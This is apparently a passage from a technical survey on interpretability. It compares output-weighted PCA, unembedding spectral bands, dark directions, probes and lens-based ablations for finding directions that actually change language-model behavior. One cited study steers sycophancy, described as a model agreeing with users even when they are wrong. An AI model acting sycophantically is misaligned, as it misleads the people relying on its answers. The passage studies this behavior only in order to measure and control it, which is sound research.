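No published intervention experiment seems to compare output-weighted principal components with ordinary ones from the same activations. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It compares a direction tied to the model's prediction with the directions of greatest variance, and finds angles of about 84 and 86 degrees on two sets of texts. The two criteria therefore select different directions. But almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with hundreds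 of dimensions, so the angles don't show that either criterion selects directions that are better at changing behavior.

Barez and colleagues describe a benchmark on which ordinary PCA did worse than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders, at both steering models and detecting concepts. They point out that much of the interesting information depends on context, and that real features overlap while principal components have to be perpendicular. Weighting by $W_U$ solves neither problem. A fair comparison would erase the same number of directions of each type, match the size of the changes, and check the effect on both the intended answer and unrelated text.

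### Dividing the unembedding into bands

Directions can also come from the unembedding alone, without any activations. The singular value decomposition writes

$$W_U = U S V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, and the unembedding stretches each by its singular value in $S$. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) divides these directions into bands, from the most to the least stretched. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that one can then keep only the part of an activation in a given band, or remove that part and leave the rest.

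If $V_b$ contains the directions of band $b$, keeping only that band gives $V_b V_b^\top h$, and removing it gives $h - V_b V_b^\top h$. The projections onto all the bands sum to the original activation. The 5% of directions with the smallest singular values form what Cancedda calls the dark space, which would be about 38 of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small. A lens that uses $W_U$ directly will show almost nothing of what is stored there.

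Cancedda found that dark directions are important for attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive a large share of attention although their content is of little use for the prediction. Tokens with relatively more of their activation in the dark space also received more attention on average. According to *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), the activation at the first token lies almost entirely in the dark space, so it can attract attention without distorting the logits.

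A small singular value therefore shows that a direction has little direct effect, but it doesn't measure the total effect. Discarding the lowest band as noise would remove the signal that attention heads use to find the sink. The bands also don't account for how activations vary. If every activation has the same coordinate along a direction, that direction contributes no differences between inputs, even if $W_U$ stretches it strongly. Output-weighted PCA therefore uses both $W_U$ and the covariance.

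### An inner product from the unembedding

Whether two directions count as perpendicular depends on how one measures angles. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed in 2023 to choose the measure so that concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular directions. The language of a word and its grammatical gender might be two such concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates their definitions. A concept's direction in the unembedding space is the one shared by all pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". For two unembedding vectors $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$, the measure that Park and colleagues use in practice is

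$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma'$$

where the covariance is over all tokens in the vocabulary, each counted once.

Suppose the covariance matrix has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and two concepts have the directions (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their usual cosine similarity is 0.6. Under the new measure, their product is 2 × 2 / 4 − 1 × 1 = 0, so they are perpendicular.

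The measure also gives a direction for interventions. The intervention for the first concept is its direction, (2, 1), multiplied by the inverse covariance, which gives (0.5, 1). Adding this to the final activation raises the first concept's logit difference by 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 and leaves the second's unchanged, since 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0. Adding (2, 1) instead would also raise the second concept's logit difference by 3.

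For activations, the corresponding measure uses the covariance matrix instead of its inverse. The squared length of a change $\delta$ is then $\delta^\top\,\text{Cov}(\gamma)\,\delta$, which is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary. If each activation's average logit is subtracted, output-weighted PCA is therefore the same as ordinary PCA under Park and colleagues' measure.

According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the measure's main theoretical achievement is unifying three meanings of the claim that a model represents a concept linearly, namely that the concept has a direction, that a linear probe can measure it, and that adding a direction can change it. But the definitions concern the activation after the last layer, where no later layer can compensate for a change or erase it. At a middle layer, measuring a concept and changing it may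 not agree.

### Choosing features by what they change

Since a readable projection doesn't guarantee an effect, one can use it to name a feature and an intervention to decide whether to keep it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, do this for sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models. They project each feature's direction onto the vocabulary and take the top 20 tokens. Then they strongly activate the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens in the model's output. If it has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, they compute

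$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The feature's output score is how much the intervention increases $P$. Its input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are also among its top 20.

Two of their examples have equally clear word lists. A feature at layer 8 projects onto variants of "primary" and has an output score of 0.000005. Activating it moderately has no recognizable effect, and activating it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 projects onto variants of "hair" and has an output score of 0.808. When this feature is active, the model writes a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

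Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the layers, features mostly had high input scores and almost no output score, while the last third showed the reverse. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of target words per generated text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Random selections of the same size brought no significant improvement. However, the output score and this measure of success both count words from the same list of 20, so some improvement is expected.

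The AxBench benchmark is more independent, because another language model judges whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. When Arad and colleagues ran it at layer 20 of the larger model, selecting features raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546, or about 1.9-fold. They describe the improvement as nearly threefold, but that compares 0.546 with the 0.191 in the benchmark's published results. At layer 31, selection raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470, or about 1.2-fold. The averages after selection also appear to leave out the concepts whose features failed the test, which would make a high average easier to reach. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

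These results support selecting features by intervention more strongly than they support the projection, which only supplies the words whose probability the intervention has to raise. A feature that improves the model's reasoning without promoting particular words would get a low output score, however large its effect.

### Two interventions with principal components

Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, works with principal components of the logits themselves. The problem is that some models write out their reasoning even when the prompt forbids it. Zou compares the logits when a model shows its reasoning with those when it doesn't, and takes the top principal component $u$ of the difference. At every generated token, the intervention changes the logits to

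$$z' = z - \gamma\,(u^\top z)\,u$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the component, and Zou used values up to 5. In an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the share of responses that broke the rule fell from over 80% to under 35%.

Zou takes this as causal evidence about a subspace in the model's last six to ten layers. But the intervention happens after all the layers have run, so it can't show where in the model the behavior arises, and nothing inside the model can compensate for it at that token. It shows that logits along $u$ affect which words the model writes, which the choice of $u$ nearly guarantees.

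Zou reports a random-direction control only for a different experiment, which used a direction based on whether answers were correct. At $\gamma = 40$, this direction raised accuracy on one set of multiple-choice questions from 35.6% to 54.6%, while a random direction gave 38.6%. On a set of medical questions, it raised accuracy only from 33.2% to 37.2%, while the random direction gave 32.8%. So the correctness direction carries relevant information, but at this strength the intervention reverses the component and makes it 39 times as large.

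In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) scaled a model's activations to control sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They collected activations for 200 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt gave the user's wrong opinion as the answer, and the other gave the answer the model had chosen without hearing an opinion. They applied ordinary PCA to the differences within pairs and kept 100 or 150 directions, depending on the model. During generation, they multiplied the part of the activation within these directions by $\beta^2$ and the rest by $\beta$.

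Across three models and three sets of questions, raising $\beta$ made the answers more honest with few reversals. The average rank correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.46 for the best of four other methods. Scaling only the part within the principal directions gave a correlation of −0.21, so these directions don't control sycophancy on their own.

Chen and colleagues chose the directions without using the unembedding, then used it to label the top ten. One end of these directions projects onto words such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "fact", and the other onto words of agreement such as "indeed" and "sure", mixed with fragments of computer code. The labels fit the behavior, but the steering results don't test them, because multiplying a coordinate by $\beta^2$ increases its magnitude whether it is positive or negative. The same intervention therefore strengthens "reasoning" in one activation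 and "indeed" in another. Testing the labels would require pushing activations toward one end of a single direction and checking whether the model agrees with the user more often.

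## Why variance in logit space differs from effect on behavior

Output-weighted PCA ranks directions by how much they move the logits, but larger movements don't always change the output more. The softmax cancels some large movements, and some small ones change the model's answer. Before the last layer, a direction that hardly reaches the logits can still affect how the model normalizes its activations or where its attention goes.

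### Three changes to the same logits

Suppose the vocabulary is "8", "6" and "soup", with logits of 4, 3 and −6. The softmax gives them probabilities of 73.1%, 26.9% and 0.003%. The table shows what happens when we add each of three vectors to these logits.

| Added to the logits | Squared size | New probabilities | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3) | 27 | 73.1%, 26.9%, 0.003% | 0 |
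| (0, 0, 3) | 9 | 73.1%, 26.9%, 0.07% | 0.0005 |
| (−1, 1, 0) | 2 | 26.9%, 73.1%, 0.003% | 0.46 |

The first change is the largest but has no effect, and only the third, which is the smallest, changes the top answer. Subtracting each change's average from its entries reduces the first change to zero, but the second becomes (−1, −1, 2), and its squared size is still three times that of the third.

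In a real vocabulary, nearly every token is like "soup", because only a few tokens are plausible at most positions. A direction that raises and lowers the logits of thousands of implausible tokens can therefore have a large variance in logit space without affecting what the model writes.

Variance in logit space is an average of squared sizes like those in the table. Let $h$ be the final normalized activation, $\mu$ its mean over many texts, and $v$ a direction of length 1. Mean ablation of $v$ changes the logits by $-(v \cdot (h - \mu))\,W_U v$, and the average squared size of this change is

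$$\text{Var}(v \cdot h)\;\|W_U v\|^2$$

This is the variance that movement along $v$ alone produces in the logits. It depends on how much the activation varies along $v$ and how strongly the unembedding stretches $v$, but not on which tokens are plausible.

### Weighting tokens by their probability

The softmax gives an exact formula for the effect of a change. If we add $\delta_i$ to the logit of each token $i$, the new probabilities are $p'_i = p_i e^{\delta_i} / \sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j}$. Inserting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

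$$\text{KL}(p \parallel p') = \ln \sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j} - \sum_i p_i \delta_i$$

If every $\delta_i$ equals the same number $c$, both terms equal $c$ and the divergence is zero.

For small changes we can replace $e^{\delta}$ by $1 + \delta + \delta^2/2$ and $\ln(1 + x)$ by $x - x^2/2$. The terms of first order cancel, which leaves

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_i p_i \delta_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i \delta_i\Big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)\,\delta$$

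The formula equals half the variance of the $\delta_i$, with each weighted by its probability $p_i$. The same weighting can correct output-weighted PCA. For (−1, 1, 0), the formula gives ½ × (1.00 − 0.21) = 0.39 nats, fairly close to the exact 0.46.

We can also write this measure as a sum over pairs of tokens:

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,(\delta_i - \delta_j)^2$$

Each term contains the squared change in the log-odds between two tokens. The pair "8" and "6" has a weight of 0.2, while "8" and "soup" has a weight of 0.00002. The ordinary squared size, after subtracting the average, is a sum over the same pairs with equal weights.

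These weights depend on the context. A direction that separates digits from one another matters just before the model answers the spider question, but hardly at all when the next word has to be a verb. Averaging the probability-weighted measure over many texts gives a single ranking of directions, but that ranking can be wrong for a particular prompt.

### What the weighted measure omits

The approximation can fail badly for large changes because its weights come from the original probabilities. For example, adding 12 to the logit of "soup" makes it the top token, with a probability of 84%. The exact divergence is 1.86 nats, but the approximation gives 0.002. It also underestimates the smaller change (0, 0, 3) by a factor of more than three. For strong interventions, it is therefore better to calculate the divergence from the actual outputs.

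The formula also takes the change in the final logits as given. When the change is made at a middle layer, finding its effect on the final logits requires running the remaining layers or approximating them. Multiplying the middle-layer change by $W_U$ leaves out everything that later layers do in response, including self-repair. One can multiply by the Jacobian for the particular prompt instead, but this again works only for small changes.

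The third omission is the effect on later positions. Suppose we swap "spider" for "ant" at the word "webs" in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The next word is "is" for either animal, so the divergence at "webs" may be close to zero. Attention can still carry the change to the last position, where the answer becomes "6". A measure of the total effect would have to include the divergence at every later position.

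### Small movements between likely tokens

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tests how much the two measures disagree in ten trained models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Xu changed only the final residual stream, where no later layer can compensate, and held the normalization divisor fixed.

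These directions make up the dark space, the 5% that the unembedding stretches least. On 1,024 web documents, Xu replaced the activation's component in the dark space with its average over other documents. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random subspaces.

Changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than random changes, yet they changed the predictions several times as much, measured by KL divergence. They replaced the top token in 25% to 48% of documents, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes. The changes were matched in length, so the bottom band's effect was not larger just because the activation has a larger component there.

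Xu's explanation is that likely tokens differ along these directions while the vocabulary as a whole does not. For example, "cup" and "glass" are both plausible after "She poured the milk into the". A singular value measures how widely all the rows of $W_U$ spread along a direction, so it can be small even if the direction separates these two words. Consistent with this explanation, the bottom band contains several times the expected 5% of the squared difference between the two most likely tokens' rows.

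Much of this comes from word frequency. Xu found that pairs of tokens drawn according to their average probability differed 7 to 11 times as much along the bottom band as pairs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The model's top two candidates in a given context differed 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the pairs drawn by probability. The bottom band therefore helps separate common tokens in general, and the top candidates somewhat more.

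The best evidence for this explanation comes from raising the softmax temperature, which divides all the logits by a constant and makes the probabilities more equal. At a temperature of 8, changes in the bottom band had 0.09 to 0.30 times the effect of random changes, which almost exactly matches how far they moved the logits (0.09 to 0.29 times as far). The directions and the changes were the same as before, so only the weights on the tokens can explain the difference.

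Individual documents varied widely around these averages. In the median document, changing the bottom band raised the prediction error barely more than a random change did, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the increase beyond that from a random change. Directions with large singular values also matter. In nine of the ten models, removing the top 5% raised the error at least as much as removing the bottom 5%, because it moved the logits much further.

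Xu also compared ways of choosing which 20% of directions to discard. Discarding those with the smallest singular values increased the error by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than discarding random ones. When Xu instead ranked the same directions by the probability-weighted measure, discarding the lowest 20% increased the error by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than discarding random ones.

A third method did better still in most models, although it doesn't use the probabilities. It accounts for how activations vary and in effect keeps the highest-variance principal components of the logits, much like output-weighted PCA. This counts in favor of variance in logit space. At the final layer, the serious mistake seems to be ranking directions by singular value alone, and adding probability weights to the third method helped only in a minority of cases. However, the test measures average error on web text, which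 would hardly change if a model lost a distinction that matters on only a few prompts.

Whether to keep the bottom directions also depends on the task. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied vectors that each represent a whole text. Search engines compare these vectors to find passages with similar meanings. When they applied the logit lens to such vectors from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, the top tokens were mostly frequent words that were uninformative about the text.

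They traced these words to the directions that the unembedding stretches most and least. Removing both sets of directions improved results on a standard set of text-comparison tasks by up to 14.1%. The same directions can therefore help a model choose its next word while making its activations worse for comparing the meanings of texts.

### One direction with nearly all the variance

In the middle of a model, a few tokens can account for almost all the variance because they have enormous activations, which researchers call massive activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component in Pythia-160M explains 5% of the variance at the embedding, about 93% in the middle layers and 64% after the last layer, but only 6% after the final normalization.

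A small example shows how normalization can have this effect. Suppose one token in a hundred has a coordinate of 100 along some direction and all the others have 0. The variance along that direction is 99. If the variance along all other directions adds up to 10, the first direction explains 91% of the total. Rescaling every activation to a squared length of 10 shrinks the large coordinate to about 3.2. The variance along the first direction then falls to 0.1, which is only 1% of the total.

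The direction can have this much variance without containing any information about the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first principal component explains 97% of the variance, but only 3% without the first token of each text. Delisle and Tan replaced the activation's coordinate on this component with either its average over all tokens or its average at the same position in other texts, and measured the model's prediction error in nats.

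| Model | Unchanged | Average over all tokens | Average at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.975 | 4.198 | 4.054 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 |

In Llama, replacing the value along this direction with its average over all tokens greatly increases the error, while replacing it with the average for each position makes no difference. The value has to be very large at the first token and ordinary elsewhere, but it doesn't have to depend on what the text says. A researcher who saw only the first two columns would see high variance and a large ablation effect, take both as evidence that the direction is important, and might wrongly conclude that it represents some concept.

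Position explains less in Qwen, where replacing the coordinate with the average for its position still raises the error considerably. Without the first token, the component still explains 99.7% of the variance. The very large activations in Qwen evidently aren't confined to one fixed position.

When one direction dominates, variance explained is also a poor measure of how well a method reconstructs the rest of an activation. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. But a single direction accounted for about 99.9% of it, so the 0.04% that the autoencoders missed equaled a third of the variance outside that direction.

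This difference affected attempts to change the model's behavior. Delisle and Tan chose features by how much damage ablating them caused, then used them to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the grammatical subject changed. A successful edit also had to leave the verb alone when only another noun changed.

With the original ranking, edits in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B never succeeded. Excluding features that align with the dominant direction raised the success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%. Most edits still failed, so the dominant direction accounted for only some of the failures. In Gemma-2-2B, where this direction explains less of the variance, the rate was about 64% with either ranking.

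### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

Projecting into logit space reduces the influence of massive activations, partly because normalization shrinks them. The unembedding may also give little weight to the directions they occupy. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* traces the large vector at the first token of LLaMa2 13B to an MLP block near the start of the model. The block writes this vector almost entirely into the dark space, where it remains until the last few layers erase it.

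This vector would rank as nearly irrelevant by variance in logit space, but removing the dark directions from the residual stream after an early layer greatly increases the prediction error. To find out why, Cancedda exchanged the removed components between different texts instead of deleting them. The first token is the same marker in every text, so the exchange preserved its activation but changed those of all other tokens. The sharp increase in error disappeared, then returned when Cancedda removed the components only at the first token.

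The dark directions matter here mainly because they maintain the attention sink, which heads use when no earlier token is useful. When Cancedda kept these directions and removed another quarter of all directions after layer 12, the error rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. This fits the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where a fixed value at each position was enough. A projection onto the logits correctly suggests that the vector carries no information about the next word, but it doesn't show what would happen if the vector were removed.

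Directions where the unembedding matrix $W_U$ is almost zero can still affect the output through normalization. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies neurons in the last MLP layer that write large vectors into these directions. These neurons can't directly raise one token's logit above another's, but they make the activation longer. The final normalization then divides the activation by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident.

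An outlier coordinate distorted the logit lens's readout in the same way in an earlier example, but here the model's own output changes. Direct logit attribution treats the divisor as fixed, so it would give such a neuron a contribution close to zero.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average value and measured the change in the model's error. They then repeated this while holding the divisor at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference. For six neurons that write into the near-null directions, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The researchers also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

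Ablating these neurons rarely changes the most likely token, so a test that checks only the top answer would also miss them. KL divergence would detect the change in confidence, but only if the divisor can change as it does in the model. Xu's main comparison fixed the divisor, so the bottom band's effects there came directly from the logits and would add to the effects of this mechanism.

### A small share of a concept vector

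Activations can also contain parts that have little variance but strongly affect a particular behavior. The Jacobian lens gives a way to test this. Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the J-space as the set of points that can be formed by adding non-negative multiples of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set closest to it. Without the limit on the number of vectors, the sum could reproduce far more of the activation, because there are more lens vectors than dimensions.

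Gurnee and colleagues first split vectors that represent single concepts. To get each vector, they recorded the activation just before the model answers a request such as "Tell me about France" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. The J-space component, built here from 16 lens vectors, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of each vector's variance. Variance here means the share of squared length, so the component is about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

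They then returned to the task in which the model thinks of a sport, or something from another category, and names it. This time they swapped the concept for another along either the J-space component or the remainder, scaling both changes to the same size. The new concept reached the model's top five answers on 59% of trials with the J-space component and 5% with the remainder. Swapping the raw lens vectors succeeded on 88%.

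The changes were equally large, so the remainder didn't fail merely because it was too small. The method partly guarantees this result, though, because the task is to say the concept's name, which the concept's lens vector promotes by definition. The experiment shows that variance is a poor guide to which part of the vector controls the answer, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model reasons with the J-space component.

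A second experiment tests this more directly, using questions where the model has to work out a concept without naming it. For each concept, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations from prompts that imply it through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. The J-space component, now built from 25 lens vectors, explained about 10–15% of the resulting vector's variance.

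Across 90 prompts, swapping the J-space component put the answer for the new concept first 61% of the time, about the same as the 60% for raw lens vectors. Swapping the remainder succeeded 28% of the time, even though the remainder held 85–90% of the variance. The J-space component therefore had more than twice the success rate with far less of the variance, though the remainder also had some effect.

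Swapping the remainder could have worked by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues clamped the original concept's J-space coordinates while swapping the remainder. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, and from 5% to zero in the experiment with named concepts.

This is good evidence that most of the remainder's effect passes through the J-space. But clamping also holds the coordinates for the original concept, "spider", at their usual values, so they continue to favor "8" whatever else changes. The experiment therefore shows that the remainder seldom overrides those coordinates, but not that the model could answer correctly without the remainder, which may contain information about the question or the surrounding text.

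Whole activations have a similar imbalance. At the layers where the Jacobian lens gives meaningful readouts, the active lens vectors explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what an equal number of random directions explained. Anyone who kept only the directions with the most variance could easily discard the ones that changed the most answers.

### Probes that fit well and change nothing

A direction with very little variance can also look important when it isn't. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens with ordinary regression probes, which find the weighted sum of an activation's coordinates that best predicts some quantity. Along a principal component with variance $\sigma^2$, the probe's weight is

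$$w = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{coordinate}, \text{target})}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has no penalty, so $\lambda$ is zero, and a tiny variance in the denominator can turn a tiny accidental covariance into a large weight.

Suppose we have 8,000 examples, a target with a variance of 1, and two components unrelated to the target. By chance, each component's covariance with the target is still typically about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the component's standard deviation. For a component with a standard deviation of 10, the covariance is about 0.11 and the weight is 0.001. For one with a standard deviation of 0.01, the covariance is only 0.00011, but the weight is 1.1. A penalty of $\lambda = 10{,}000$ reduces the second weight to 0.00009 and hardly changes the first.

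Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the names of 8,000 people. They used probes to predict each person's year of birth from the activation at the end of the name. They then replaced the activation's coordinate along the probe's direction with the coordinate from another person's activation, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to the other person's. For comparison, they trained a direction specifically to make this intervention succeed.

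| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error after transplanting | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 |
| Regression with penalty | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 |

The ordinary probe fitted the birth years best, but transplanting its coordinate gave the same error as doing nothing. The probe with a penalty fitted them less well, but transplanting its coordinate roughly halved the error. Its direction was 26 degrees from the one trained on interventions, compared with 85 degrees for the ordinary probe. This similarity is informative because the penalized probe's direction came from regression alone, although Emneby and colleagues used intervention results to choose the strength of the penalty.

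Testing the probes on new names would have exposed the problem in Llama. The ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 on the names used for fitting to 0.38 on new ones, while the penalized probe's error hardly changed. But the same check would have missed the problem in a small transformer that predicts sequences from a three-state random process. There, the ordinary probe fitted new data about ten times better than the penalized one, even though steering with it had virtually no effect. More than 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight was on a single direction with almost no variance.

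Choosing the direction with the most variance would not have solved this. The first principal component of the Llama activations had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times that of the penalized probe's direction, yet the probe put little weight on it. The penalty favors directions that vary together with the target, which need not be the ones that vary most. It is less clear how far this applies to other cases, because the Llama experiment covers one attribute in one model, and even the best direction left nearly half of the original error.

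Another reason the ordinary probe failed is that transplanting along its direction moved the activation much less than transplanting along the penalized probe's. Two people's coordinates typically differ by about 0.2 along the ordinary probe's direction and by 2.8 along the penalized probe's. A larger change might have altered the predicted decade, but it would have given the coordinate a value that it never takes for any of the names, so the result would be weak evidence about how the model normally produces a birth year.

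## Finding the behaviors that output-aligned directions miss

Changing a direction can alter a model's answer on one task and have no effect on another that needs the same information. A researcher who tests a lens vector only with questions about the concept it names will therefore overestimate how much of the model's behavior depends on that vector. The best evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different tasks on the same text.

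### One passage and four tasks

In the experiment with eight passages in unnamed languages, swapping "Spanish" for "French" on the question's tokens changed the model's answers about the language, but not the language it used to continue the passage. The answers matched French on essentially every trial, whether the model had to name the language or use it to answer another question. For example, it gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for hello, and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro.

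A fourth task was to identify whether the passage switches to another language partway through. The model still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text, even though the swap had replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations.

The swap shows that the model doesn't need "Spanish" at the question's tokens to continue the passage or notice the inserted sentence, although it may still use it at the passage's own tokens. Someone who only read the lens could easily have concluded that all four kinds of task use "Spanish", because it appeared in the readouts at similar rates in each. The result may also depend on the model, since Gemma-2-9b did continue in French in *JLence*.

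### A count that the lens doesn't show

In a second experiment, the relevant word is missing from the readouts. The model reads a passage whose lines are all about the same length. To continue it in the same format, the model has to track how many characters fit on a line. Gurnee and colleagues compared this task with two questions, one asking for the number of characters and the other for the first letter of that number. They then swapped every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties, this time at every token position.

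| Task | Number words in the readouts | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line break in about the right place | Same place |
| State the count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the count's first letter | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The table describes one passage, but the pattern held across eleven passages. Number words appeared most often when the model needed the count for a further step, even though it never had to write a number.

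The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks, because swapping two inactive coordinates changes almost nothing. The model must have some information about line length, or it couldn't break the lines correctly. The experiment shows that this information isn't stored along the lens vectors for numbers, but doesn't show where it is stored.

A direction that tracks the position in a line has to make a line break more likely, not the token "46", so we shouldn't expect the lens to label it "46". The lens also favors features that change slowly, as Ostrow and colleagues found, but a running character count changes at every token.

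Grammar shows a similar pattern. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model either to predict the next word of a passage or to name a property of the passage, such as the part of speech that must come next. When predicting, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readouts. It did appear, at three positions in the same passage, when the model had to name the part of speech. They found similar results for tense, dialect, register, grammatical number and tone.

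They also looked for such properties without using the vocabulary. For each property, they took the difference between the average activations on texts with and without it, then removed the part that lens vectors could reproduce. A past-tense sentence moved the activation six standard deviations along the remaining direction, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. When they told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "Python" rose in the readouts, but the activation hardly moved along the remaining direction for Python code. "Python" can therefore appear in a readout because the model was told to imagine Python, even when the text is not Python code.

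Sparse autoencoder features give a rough measure of how much the lens leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues found that, even at the best layer, only about 15% of the features in the dictionary project sharply onto a few lens vectors, excluding those that simply promote the next token. Many of the others seem to mark routine details, such as the loop variable in a program or the first digit of a page range in a citation. These features may matter a great deal for fluent text, but their projections onto the vocabulary look like noise.

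### Removing the most active lens vectors

The swaps test one concept at a time. For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active lens vectors at each token position and removed the activation's projection onto each, over a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the ablation wouldn't simply block the answer. They also ran a heavier ablation over more layers. The tests covered fourteen tasks, with arithmetic counted twice, once with written steps and once without.

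| Effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a given text, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Scores fall well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, trivia, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a Caesar cipher, writing sonnets |
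| Depends on the format | Arithmetic word problems, which suffer much less when the model writes out its steps |

Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero but changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less. The predictions that changed often depended on something the model had to infer, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

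Gurnee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of thinking each task requires. The tasks that survive need only a classification, a comparison or a remembered fact, while the others require the model to infer something and then write text based on it. This explanation fits most of the results, but it fits trivia less well because trivia also mainly requires remembered facts.

The format of the answer could explain some of the difference. In all five tasks that survive, the model chooses from a few options or copies from a given text. In the seven that collapse, it has to produce the answer itself, so it can go wrong in far more ways. In a sonnet, an early mistake can also spoil the lines that follow. Asking the same trivia questions with and without answer options would show how much the format matters.

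Arithmetic is the clearest comparison because the problems are the same in both formats. Suppose three boxes hold 12 eggs each and 5 eggs break. To answer directly, the model has to compute 36 internally and keep it available until it subtracts 5. If it writes "3 × 12 = 36" first, it can read the 36 back from the text. This is Gurnee and colleagues' explanation for why the ablation harms written-out solutions less than direct answers.

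Their procedure probably adds to the difference. When the model is about to write "36", that token is among its most likely next tokens, so the ablation spares its lens vector. When the model answers directly, "36" is usually not a likely next token, and the ablation can remove it. Repeating the test without sparing any tokens would distinguish between the two explanations, but it would also damage the final answers.

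A vector's effect can depend on the layer as well as the task. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 sentences that imply a concept, such as France, and ablated the concept's vector in the earlier part of the layer range where the lens is readable. The model could still name the concept when asked to, but it made the mistake already described, naming the concept when asked for something else, about five times as often. Ablating the vector in later layers made the model less likely to say the concept in either task. Someone who tested only naming in the earlier layers would have concluded that the vector does nothing there.

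### One vector for many questions

If a lens vector captures a concept rather than one particular answer, the same swap should work for many questions about that concept. In their broader test, Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps, 48 each for countries, months, animals and number words. Of these, 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength.

The total hides large differences between categories, so testing only one category could have given a very different success rate. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 cases (88%), while swaps between number words never succeeded. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, mostly months.

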